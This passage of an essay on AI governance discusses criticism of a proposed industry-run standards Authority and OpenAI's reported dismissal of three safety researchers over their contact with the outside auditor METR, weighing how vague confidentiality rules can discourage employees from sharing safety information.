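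That reply deals better with the companies' motives than with the likely effects. The founders would still decide what counts as a frontier model, which tests matter and who may audit. If governments or large customers later required the Authority's approval, smaller developers would have to meet standards they had no part in writing. Two dominant laboratories could also end up certifying each other without making anything much safer, as Ehsan suggests.

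Gomez has a commercial interest too, since Cohere competes with all three companies, but that doesn't make his charge wrong. The companies could answer much of it by giving smaller developers and outside experts real votes, and by publishing the evidence behind each standard. The reported plan had not settled either point. Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, objected more simply that AI companies can't be left to regulate themselves. Committee seats for outsiders wouldn't meet that objection, which calls for a regulator.

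### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

All these arrangements depend on employees who are willing to talk to outsiders. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had asked METR to audit the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

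OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not publish the details or link the dismissals to METR, and it denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

Korbak gave a different account, in which OpenAI had said in conversation, but not in writing, that the reason was how Korbak communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang reported being accused of reading an executive's email, but said the company had granted the access for recruiting and its technical staff had not acted on a request to remove it. Balesni believed all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

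On 8 October the three published a four-page letter. They denied wrongdoing in their contact with METR, and denied leaking concerns about whether OpenAI could still monitor its new Astra model. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the letter described Balesni's "cross-company work" on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. "Cross-company" could mean across OpenAI's departments or with other AI companies. If it meant other companies, Balesni was doing the kind of informal exchange that von Hippel found among steel engineers.

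The dismissals, the letter, OpenAI's statement and Korbak's role as the contact for METR are on the public record, but the reasons for the dismissals are not. Each side has an obvious interest in its own version, and neither has shown outsiders which information reached whom or which rule was broken. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for saying little about former employees. METR could settle part of the dispute, because it knows what Korbak told it.

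OpenAI had invited METR in, so Korbak, unlike a typical whistleblower, did not need to go behind the company's back to talk to it. The two sides dispute how much discretion an employee has once the company has approved the contact. A company is entitled to protect some secrets even from an auditor it has hired. But auditors learn a good deal from informal answers, and employees will give fewer of them if they clear every sentence with a lawyer.

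The case could discourage others even if OpenAI was right, because its staff can't tell from the public explanation what they must avoid. Suppose an employee talks to outside evaluators 50 times a year and thinks each conversation has a 1 in 200 chance of later counting as a violation. By that estimate, the chance of at least one violation in a year is about 22 per cent. Vague rules therefore create the most risk for people whose job is to share safety information, who can protect themselves only by sharing less.

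Von Hippel does not report that the steel mill staff who gave away their firm's rolling technique were fired. AI companies have much more to lose from a careless conversation, so they will probably never give their researchers that much freedom. They could write down in advance what staff may tell an evaluator. They could also let evaluators look things up themselves, so that less depends on individual judgement. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and urged other laboratories to do the same.
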